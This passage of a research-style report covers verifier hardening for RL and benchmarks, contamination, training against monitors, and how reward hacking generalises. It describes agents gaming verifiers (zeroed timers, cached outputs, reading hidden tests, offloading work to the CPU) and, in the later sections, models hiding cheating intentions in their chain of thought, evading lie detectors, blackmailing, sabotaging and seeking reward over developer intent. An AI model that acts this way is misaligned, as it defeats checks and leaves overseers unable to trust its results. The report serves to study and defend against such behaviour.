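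The June version is simpler. It scores inside the agent's container, and a single solver attempt is the only check on each repair. It also has a shared store of repairs, so a fix for one task can be applied to others with the same scoring code. Terminal-Bench's official repository has adopted an early version of the loop for auditing. Developers use similar methods on training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that probed the model's training environments. The developers repaired the flaws it found and ran it again, until it could no longer exploit any of the environments.

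### Results on Terminal-Bench

Zeng and colleagues tested their loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, carried out the attacks and repairs. Stronger models then made three attempts at each task in its original form, after separation and after the full loop. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker. The last row shows the legitimate solve rate, the share of honest attempts that the verifier accepts.

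| Share of attempts that passed | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with descriptions of eight known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation accounts for most of the improvement against attackers who can't see the code. It works especially well against the eight known exploits, all of which tamper with programs the verifier uses, such as the shell or the Python interpreter. After separation, attackers who had read about these exploits did worse than attackers with no help, presumably because they wasted time on methods that no longer worked. The 5.2% in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well the verifiers would resist new exploits.

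Separation barely hinders attackers who can read the verifier's code, because they can look for whatever the tests fail to check. The loop reduced the success rate of these attacks to 63.1%, and at least one of the three attempts still succeeded on 72% of tasks. This is the more worrying result for a public benchmark, since anyone can usually read its code. In a training run, the developer can keep the code hidden.

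The legitimate solve rate fell from 93.1% to 91.2%, a difference of about six attempts out of 306, which could easily be chance. The rate counts every pass by a model with ordinary instructions as legitimate, so if some of the original passes were undeserved, the true loss is smaller.

Most of the benefit against unaided attackers came early. Their success rate was 18.3% after two rounds, 13.1% after five and 12.1% after fifteen. The success rate of attackers who could see the code fell for longer, from 76.8% after two rounds to 72.9% after five and 63.1% after fifteen.

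The researchers also ran the loop with parts removed. Without separation, unaided attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time, and known exploits succeeded 82.0% of the time. When the fixer could not change the output specification, unaided attacks succeeded 24.2% of the time, about twice as often as with the full loop.

The loop did less well on SETA's automatically generated tasks. The success rate of Opus 5's unaided attacks on 155 of these tasks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and at least one attack still succeeded on half of them. Legitimate solve rates also fell by more, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

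The method is cheap. Model fees for 105 Terminal-Bench tasks came to about $153, or $1.45 per task, excluding some calls to judges and reviewers. A laboratory that has paid hundreds of dollars for a task could repeat the loop whenever a stronger model appears.

### KernelBench and known exploits

In KernelBench, an agent writes a program for a graphics processor. The program must match the output of a reference program and run faster, and the score is the reference's running time divided by the new program's. An agent can raise this score by making the timer return zero. During the June loop, one attacker found the reference model in the computer's memory and made it do useless work before each timed run, for a reported speed-up of 93,862 times.

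Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 KernelBench tasks. These all use the same scoring code, so the shared store of repairs was very effective. The final verifier for the first task combined fixes from 13 other tasks. To test that verifier, they collected 15 published exploits and had Gemini 3.1 Pro make 133 attempts based on them. The attack success rate fell from 62% to 0%.

However, they generated the attack programs once and rescored them against each version of the verifier, so the attacker could never adapt. They argue that this makes no difference because their attacker saw neither the verifier's code nor its verdicts. That holds for a one-off evaluation, but a model in training receives the verdicts as rewards.

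In the October results, hardening the verifier helped much less when the attacker could see its code. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's unaided attack rate fell from 93.1% to 3.1% after separation and to zero after the loop. When Opus 5 could see the code, the rate fell only from 98.1% to 81.1%.

In one of these tasks, the program must average the values in a very large array. The attacker returned correct results while the verifier checked correctness, then returned zeros while the verifier measured speed. The fixer made the verifier check every timed result. The attacker then computed the answer once and returned the stored copy each time, so the fixer supplied new input for every run. After this repair, the in-loop attacker failed three times and the loop stopped. But Opus 5 later found another exploit by moving the calculation to the computer's main processor, where the graphics processor's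 timer didn't count it.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* likewise notes that, in its own search for faults, a false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases.

### When repairs reject honest work

A verifier that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the fixer can always reach zero by being too strict. The June loop came close to this on KernelBench, where it tested each repair with the reference solution instead of a fresh solver to save effort. The task's instructions demonstrate load_inline, the standard function for adding custom GPU code, but the reference solution never uses it. When the fixer blocked load_inline along with some exploits, the reference solution still passed and the loop accepted the repair.

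The final verifier blocked every attack in the test, but it also rejected every honest solution from both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. A model trained with it as the reward would have learned nothing. Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer a rejected honest solution and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks, and the legitimate solve rates rose to 98% and 92%. The attack success rate stayed at zero, so the stricter checks had added no protection against the test attacks.

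The loop had already found the problem by itself in round 11, when the fixer tested its own solution that used load_inline and narrowed the check after the solution failed. Later rounds copied the original check back from the shared store.

A single large repair has similar risks. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated Terminal-Bench task and asked the fixer to block them all at once. The table compares this single repair with the full loop, again with Opus 5.

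| Method | Honest attempts that passed | Unaided attacks | Attacks with code in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, without acceptance checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| One repair, with acceptance checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Full loop, without acceptance checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Without review, replay and a fresh solve, the single repair lowered legitimate success by 11 points. The full loop lost 20 more points without these checks than with them, and stopped only a few more attacks. The full loop stopped more attacks than the single repair, but it also cost about six times as much to run, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

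The June loop's only check on Terminal-Bench was one solver attempt, and the legitimate solve rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by a similar amount there, from 76.1% to 65.2% across 77 tasks. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer blocked a fake result by comparing the program's intermediate calculations with a reference, but the new test also rejected legitimate programs that used a slightly different method.

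False rejections can even make the remaining exploits more rewarding, because group-relative training gives an exploit a larger advantage when the honest attempts beside it fail. Developers therefore need to look for both false acceptances and false rejections. Liu and colleagues did this for 17,861 programming tasks whose tests had already passed the usual validation by failing on the faulty program and passing on the reference fix. For each task, a model could write plausible but wrong patches, and correct patches that differed from the reference, and run the real tests on them. It judged 30.0% of the test suites too loose and 17.6% too strict. In one strict case, a program's help text left out an option. A patch that added the option to the printed text scored zero because the test expected the function to return the text instead of printing it.

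*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that combine many web services, also reports both kinds of error, found when a separate team attacked the finished verifier. One check rejected correct amounts of money unless they had a currency label, which the agent could not have known to include.

Rubrics can go through a similar process. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a model writes an answer meant to exploit the rubric, and a judge compares the exploit's score with an honest answer's. The rubric passes if the honest answer leads by more than 0.20 and scores between 0.15 and 0.92. The lower limit rules out rubrics that honest work can't satisfy, and the upper limit rules out those that leave little room to improve. If the rubric fails, the system normally accepts a rewrite only if it shifts the gap between the two scores by at least 0.15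 in the honest answer's favor and keeps the honest score within the limits.

### Testing the repair

Developers often confirm a repair by rerunning the old exploit. This is necessary, but a different exploit may reach the same weakness. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro. An agent had read the official fix in the project's history, so the team removed the history. The old command failed, but another copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The team deleted that copy, and no agent found the protected material in further attempts.

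In another task, agents had to build a description of an industrial robot from its 3D shapes. Three models downloaded an existing description instead, each from a different place. The team blocked the network entirely, because blocking only those three addresses would have left many others available. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. That attempt solved the task honestly, which showed that the task was still possible but much harder than the original scores had suggested.

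Luo and colleagues also warn that a repair must change something the software uses. One task's configuration named the commit containing the official fix, but the software that ran the task ignored that field. Deleting the field would have looked like a repair but had no effect. These are only three case studies, but *Avalon-M1* reports the same pattern in training, where blocking one route often led agents to the next. For example, when its developers blocked access to a project's history, agents turned to the network.

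### Weaker models against stronger attackers

Developers want verifiers that will also resist future models, but they can't test against those models yet. Both versions of the loop suggest that repairs by a weaker model can help. In June, Gemini 3 Flash made the repairs on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the success rate of unaided attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39.2% to 16.7%. In October, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA without help. After two fairly weak models, Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, repaired these tasks, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%).

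Access to the verifier's code seems to make up for much of the weaker model's disadvantage. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from Luna on Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's unaided attacks later succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 12.1% when Luna had the code.

Repairs based on a poorly informed attacker can make a verifier easier to exploit. In a June variant where the attacker could not read the code, the success rate of known exploits rose from 42.9% to 50.7% after the repairs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the attacker never tried exploits of this type and that the repairs added shell commands these exploits could take over.

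The choice of tasks also limits what these results can show. The 102 Terminal-Bench tasks were all ones that Luna could both solve and exploit. The loop can't fix exploits that only a stronger model can find. It also excludes tasks that Luna can't solve, because no solver can confirm that honest work still passes. Yet developers training stronger models most need the tasks that weaker models can't solve.

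Three failed attacks are also weak evidence that a task is safe. An exploit that works 30% of the time will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, and one that works 1% of the time will almost always go unnoticed. The attackers in these tests were told to cheat, which a model in training normally isn't, but training can search for exploits for much longer. *Avalon-M1* reports that its developers first discovered many types of exploit in the model's training attempts, not by reviewing code. Developers should therefore keep checking the attempts that pass, even after repairing a verifier.

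Some tasks need a different environment. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can distinguish the two.

Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues trained on their repaired tasks. They first had a model strengthen the loose test suites they had found, requiring every new check to follow from the task description or the software's established behaviour. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the stronger ones.

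The model trained with the stronger tests appeared to learn more slowly. By step 250, it passed 29.0% of its training tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with the original tests. But it scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every point of comparison, reaching 59.1% by step 200, while the other model never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Some of the other model's consistent passes in training must have come from patches that didn't fix the problem.

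The researchers ran most comparisons only once, and both models were small. SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests. These would tend to favour a model that had learned to satisfy weak tests, so the repairs may help more than the scores show.

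## What training and evaluation must keep apart

Liu and colleagues also scored both models on SWE-bench Verified, which has different tasks and tests, so they could see that training with the stronger tests had produced the better model.

Most objections to using one package for both training and evaluation are objections to sharing a particular part of it. A developer can share or hold back each of four parts separately. The standard of success defines what counts as doing the task, such as making a working key with no password. The verifier code checks whether an attempt meets that standard. The tasks are the instructions and starting files, and the answers are the reference solutions and anything else that reveals the result.

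Training and evaluation should use the same standard, since a pass in either should mean that the model did what the task's author wanted. The disagreements are about the other three.

### Held-out tasks and contamination

A model that has trained on a benchmark's tasks may pass them from memory, as Brown accepts. The usual reply is that a developer can use the same verifier but train on one set of tasks and test on another. This works only if the two sets are different enough.

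Contamination usually means that test material reached a model during training. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels. In exact contamination, the training data contains copies of test tasks. In semantic contamination, it contains reworded test tasks. In domain-level contamination, it contains tasks from the same distribution as the test tasks, as when both come from random splits of one benchmark. If domain-level overlap counts, training on a benchmark's official training split contaminates its test split, although most researchers treat this as normal practice.

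Test information can also influence a model without entering the training data, for example when a developer repeatedly uses scores on the same private tasks to choose between versions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes repeated querying of one held-out set as a route for leakage, separate from near-duplicates and from related samples in the training and test sets.

The answers to public benchmarks often leak too. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It also found evidence that models were more likely to pass if they had seen the problems, because they knew details that the tests required but the instructions left out.

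OpenAI encouraged people to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It later wrote that frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of this is probably real progress, but the score alone can't show how much came from ability, how much from exposure to the tasks and how much from exploits.

Further training can make a leak worse. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models that had seen test material in pretraining with models that hadn't, after the same later training. The contaminated models' lead grew with both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

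Leaks during reinforcement learning are also hard to detect afterwards. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), existing detectors work because pretraining and fine-tuning make the training text more probable. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so those detectors fail. Before training starts, developers therefore need to decide which tasks to hold out.

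### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a model gains from training on the test set itself. They used GRPO to train two copies of the same model, one on a benchmark's training split and the other, which they call the oracle, on its test split. They then scored both copies on the test split. If $P_{\text{oracle}}$ is the oracle's accuracy and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the other copy's, the Oracle Performance Gap is

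$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks and on HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
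| DeepScaleR | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

The gap was never much above 1% for a 3-billion-parameter model. It was also small with a Llama model, with another training algorithm and on three more sets of reasoning questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that testing on unseen tasks is no longer enough to measure generalisation, because models score almost the same whether or not they have seen the tasks. But we would also expect a model that had learned a general skill to do almost as well on unseen tasks. On HeadQA, the model gained 23.0 points from the training split alone, and the oracle gained 23.4. The mathematics results are less informative, because even the oracle improved by only 3 to 7 points.

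With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was much larger, between about 5% and 36%. One likely reason is that the model sees the answers during fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning it only learns whether its own answer passed. The models went through the data five times, which gives them little chance to memorise answers from rewards alone. If this is right, leaked answers do more harm than leaked tasks, at least in a short run. The comparison isn't clean, however, because the fine-tuning must have damaged the model in other ways. After fine-tuning on the MATH test set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.2%, down from 68.8% before training.

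The team's results on less familiar problems are more worrying. The team trained two models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training set than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The smaller one went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. These losses amount to only two or three problems, but for both models the benefit shrank steadily as the problems became less similar.

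An average score can also hide narrow learning. When Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, all five had nearly the same average score across the levels. But the models trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on easy ones too.

An ordinary held-out split is still useful because it catches a model that has only memorised its training tasks. But it doesn't reveal that a skill works only on tasks of the same kind, or that a model is exploiting the verifier, since a response with the right trigger word passes on both splits. Evaluators therefore also need held-out tasks that differ from the training tasks in source, type or difficulty, and they should report those scores separately.

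### A held-out verifier

If one function supplies both the reward and the score, an exploit raises both, and the result looks like an ordinary learning curve to the developer. In a small experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the experimenter asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to put its final answer inside special tags and trained it with GRPO on 100 problems. Rewarding only the tags raised their use from 44% of responses to 100%. Accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%, but the experimenter could not have seen this from the reward.

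A more sensible reward for mathematics had a similar problem. A strict verifier gave credit only for the right number inside the tags. When it supplied the training reward, the model's score on that verifier rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of responses with tags rose from 42% to 89%. If the model had learned only to add the tags, its score would still have risen to about 21%, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent gain came from formatting. A judge model that graded the final answer wherever it appeared gave the trained model 48% on 50 test problems and the untrained model 46%, a difference of one problem.

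In a third run, the reward came from a verifier that checked the last number in the response, and two measurements of accuracy moved in opposite directions. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5% when the last-number check graded the responses and the model sampled its words at random, as it does in training. It fell from 46% to 32% when the judge graded the responses and the model always chose its most probable next word. A developer who had seen only one of these measurements would have had no reason to doubt it. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the model chose its words, because the untrained model also scored about 44% on the last-number check when it always chose the most probable one. With one run per reward and 50 test problems, the experiment can't establish which verifier is best for training.

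Developers can answer this objection and keep the shared verifier if they add a held-out verifier that applies the same standard by other means. Examples include the login test for the key-pair task and the three-model panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

A developer can't detect false passes from the training record, as Moya and colleagues proved, and so needs outside information. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't remove this need, because it depends only on the model and the same verifier. Moya and colleagues propose feeding audit results back into training, but audits used this way are no longer held out, so the developer needs separate audits to measure the result of that training.

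A held-out verifier gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the training verifier. Let $T$ mean that an attempt passes the training verifier and $H$ that it passes the held-out one. The share of failed attempts that pass both is

$$P(T, H \mid \text{failure}) = P(T \mid \text{failure})\;P(H \mid T, \text{failure})$$

Training can push $P(T \mid \text{failure})$, the chance that a failed attempt passes the training verifier, close to 1. The protection from a held-out verifier then depends on $P(H \mid T, \text{failure})$, the chance that a failed attempt that passes the training verifier also passes the held-out one. If both verifiers extract answers with the same code, this chance could be nearly 1 for an exploit of that code, even if both are very accurate on ordinary attempts. Developers can estimate it by running the held-out verifier on successful exploits of the training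 verifier.

The ideal held-out verifier is never wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used such an exact verifier to score every attempt during training on damaged versions of it, which showed, step by step, how the reward diverged from the true result. A comparison model was also trained on the exact verifier to calculate how much each flaw reduced the true reward. One overly generous version reduced it in every repeated run, and the reduction was statistically significant in most of them. Few real tasks have an exact verifier, but a held-out verifier needs to score only a sample of attempts, so it can be slower and more careful than the training verifier.

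### Tasks that teach and tasks that measure

Even with fresh tasks and a perfect verifier, a good training set may be a poor benchmark. Group-relative training needs tasks that the model passes only some of the time. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a lab might discard a task once its pass rate reached about 70%.

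If each of $n$ attempts passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is 15% at a pass rate of 2%, 99% at 50% and 94% at 70%. A group of eight is therefore usually wasted on a 2% task, although with 64 attempts the chance rises to 73%. At 70%, the model can still learn from nearly every group, so laboratories that discard such tasks presumably do it because harder tasks are a better use of their computing power.

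The right tasks for training also change as the model improves. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of the 0% tasks become learnable later. Another warned that a task nobody has solved may be impossible, and suggested having a second person solve it without seeing the answer.

If a benchmark replaced its tasks this way, scores from before and after the change couldn't be compared. Suppose a model passes half of a benchmark's tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for a score of 50%. Removing the easier half would lower the same model's score to 20%. A benchmark also needs tasks that distinguish between models, including future ones. A task that no current model can solve is useless for training today, but it may be one of the best for comparing next year's models.

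Training and benchmark verifiers also need different maintenance. A developer who finds an exploit during training should fix it immediately. Benchmark maintainers who fix one should publish a new version, because the old and new scores aren't comparable until someone reruns the old models. Even a small change can matter. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, an outdated policy with one rule missing gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible cases.

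Partial credit can be useful in training when a task is so hard that no attempt passes completely. In a benchmark, it makes the average harder to interpret, because a model that half-finishes every task can score the same as one that completes half of them. A customer who needs finished work would much prefer the second model.

Partial credit is also riskier in training than it looks. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, rewards of (0, 0, 0, 0.1) produce the same advantages as rewards of (0, 0, 0, 1). If a response earns the 0.1 for creating a file with the right name, the update reinforces that response as strongly as it would a complete solution.

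Despite these differences, training and evaluation can share the same software and standard of success. One package can contain a changing pool of training tasks, with partial credit where it helps, and a fixed, numbered set of test tasks where only complete passes count.

### Training on tests of alignment

Developers also test models for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or sabotaging work. Training on such a test may reduce the misbehaviour, but whatever remains will tend to be the kind that the test misses. Customers may never notice a model that misbehaves only when nobody is checking, though they soon notice code that doesn't work.

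Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train on a model's final output, but never on the techniques used to inspect how it reached that output. Training on those techniques would teach the model to defeat them, and developers would lose their means of finding out what it is doing.

The best-known evidence concerns the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that models often state in this reasoning that they plan to cheat, so another model can read it and flag the cheating. But when developers penalise such reasoning, a model can learn to hide its intention and continue to cheat.

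A test can also lose its value if the training scenarios merely resemble those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations, which reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%.

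However, they found that training directly on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. They warn that this approach can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" while doing little about misalignment in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such situations, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

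Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like situations, and the model also did better on the broader audit. The conversations look quite different from the test, so the improvement is better evidence of a general change in behaviour. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though the team reports similar effects with reinforcement learning.

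### The case for training on some measures

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that a complete ban on training against monitors is unrealistic, because all alignment training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, such as people's ratings of a model's answers. Developers therefore have to choose which measures to use in training and which to keep for evaluation.

The post quotes a debate about detectors that read a model's internal activity. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests a developer could train on one fixed detector, then build a new one to check the result. Bronson Schoen replies that the argument depends on having a held-out detector that still works, and he expects laboratories to assume it does unless someone proves otherwise. Nanda agrees the risk needs study, but points out that many kinds of detector are possible and that training on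 one may not break the others.

Some experiments suggest that strong or varied detectors can be safe to train on. The post describes a study of lie detectors by the research group FAR. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. A detector that caught more than about 80%, a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, or a different training method could bring lying below 25%. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code. The model learned to get around a monitor that saw only the code, and around one that also read its reasoning, but it couldn't use its reasoning to get around both at once.

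Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reduced hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, by using detectors that read the model's internal activations as a training reward. Encouragingly, the detectors still worked as monitors afterwards. But hallucination is a relatively easy case, because a model that doesn't know something can admit it, and hidden sabotage may be harder to train away.

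In the FAR study, the researchers knew which responses were lies, so they could tell honest models from evasive ones. A developer training a real model seldom has that information and has to rely on another measure. This supports Schoen's demand for a held-out detector, even if Nanda is right that some training on internal activity is safe.

Another possibility is to use a test only to accept or reject finished models. The post summarises an argument for this by Matt MacDermott. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's ideas for training would produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the laboratory tries ideas at random until a model passes, the chance that this model is aligned is

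$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If the laboratory penalises failures during training instead, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, the chance may stay near 10%.

Rejecting finished models is expensive, however. Only 18% of models would pass, so the laboratory would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory picks each new idea without learning from earlier failures. If it keeps adjusting its methods until a model passes, it is optimising for the test too, although much more slowly than training would.

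Keeping a measure out of the reward doesn't protect it completely. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model's reasoning can become misleading even if developers train only on its outputs. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also make its reasoning look safe. Safe-looking reasoning can also make safe-looking outputs more likely, so training reinforces both. Developers should therefore keep testing held-out measures on examples of known misbehaviour.

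### What to share and what to hold back

Training on some measures of alignment seems defensible if the developer also keeps other measures that fail in different ways and have no influence on training. The table applies this principle to the rest of the package.

| Part | Share | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of success | The definition of a successful attempt | Nothing |
| Verifier code | The main verifier, for rewards and routine scores | A verifier that checks the same standard by other means, and audits that never influence training |
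| Tasks | The file format, tools and general types of task | A fixed test set, including tasks from other sources and of other types and difficulties |
| Answers | Reference solutions to training tasks, visible to the verifier but not the model | All answers to test tasks, including copies in training data or the sandbox |
| Tests of misbehaviour | Some detectors, after experiments on whether models learn to evade them | Detectors with different weaknesses, and test situations unlike those in training |

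## What a gameable reward teaches a model, and whether to repair the model instead

A flawed reward changes the model trained on it, while a flawed benchmark only misleads the people who read its scores. If training reinforces a trick, the finished model may use it again on a customer's work, or it may learn a broader habit that shows up in other kinds of tasks.

### How cheating generalises

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment on whether such habits spread. They took a pretrained model, taught it ways to cheat on coding tests, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the environments had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values.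 When the researchers let it work as a coding agent on the study's own code, it attempted sabotage.

Ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. After RLHF with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An evaluator who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was gone.

The researchers had made the cheating easier to learn by telling the model about it first. The experiment therefore shows that cheating on tests can lead to worse behavior, but not how often this happens in normal training. A post from December 2025, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, supports part of the result with a different method. Models fine-tuned on harmless cheats became more likely to use harmful ones.

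How far cheating spreads probably depends on the model family. EleutherAI found that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalise a tendency to cheat across coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models do. Most published training studies use Qwen models, so they may underestimate the spread in other families.

### Whether a model follows its verifier or its developers

A model can also do every task properly for the wrong reason, because it expects good work to score well. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, investigated this with OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its verifier rewards. As long as the verifier rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that follows their intentions.

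To separate the two, the team gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on made-up documents in which the verifier rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned the other on documents with these preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the set-up as a test and do whatever the testers seemed to want.

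The team used this method on checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the verifier rewards completion | Believes the verifier rewards honesty |
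|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did in the 87% condition. It became honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

The team also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the verifier over users or developers during training. Its choices between other authorities changed much less, so the late checkpoints hadn't just become easier to influence with documents. In a separate comparison, the verifier's supposed preferences shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that taught the model to cheat.

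These results may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the habit to form, or something particular to o3's training may have produced it. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, so they differ from the model OpenAI released.

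### Why training can spread a habit

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe mathematically how training spreads properties that nobody chose to reward. Let $z$ measure some trait of a response and let $s$ be its score. If training reweights responses exponentially by score, as in the worked example with the forged keys, the average of the trait changes at the rate

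$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{d\eta} = \text{Cov}(z,s)$$

This is a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait becomes more common if responses that have it tend to score better, whatever the reason. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". Their estimates closely matched the changes they measured in models trained with GRPO.

A habit reinforced by accident in one model can spread to later ones. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. OpenAI traced this to a reward model for a "Nerdy" persona, which happened to score responses with such creatures higher. New models picked up the habit because developers fine-tuned them on the resulting text.

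A more worrying trait is the habit of working out what the verifier checks and aiming for that. If a share $q$ of attempts have this habit and their pass rate is $d$ higher than that of the rest, the covariance is $q(1-q)d$. Suppose the habit raises the pass rate by 20 points in the tenth of environments whose verifiers are unsound, and makes no difference in the others. Then $d$ averages 2 points, and training makes the habit more common overall, including in environments where it doesn't raise the pass rate.

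More varied training could strengthen this effect. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity lets it dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework for measuring what makes traits spread. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

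For example, suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, and each one multiplies the odds of any strategy that earned reward by 1.01. With a single environment, the odds of a trick that works only there and the odds of a general habit of satisfying the verifier both grow by a factor of about 21,000. If 100 environments share the updates equally, each trick earns reward in only ten of them and its odds grow by a factor of about 1.1, while the general habit still earns reward in all 1,000.

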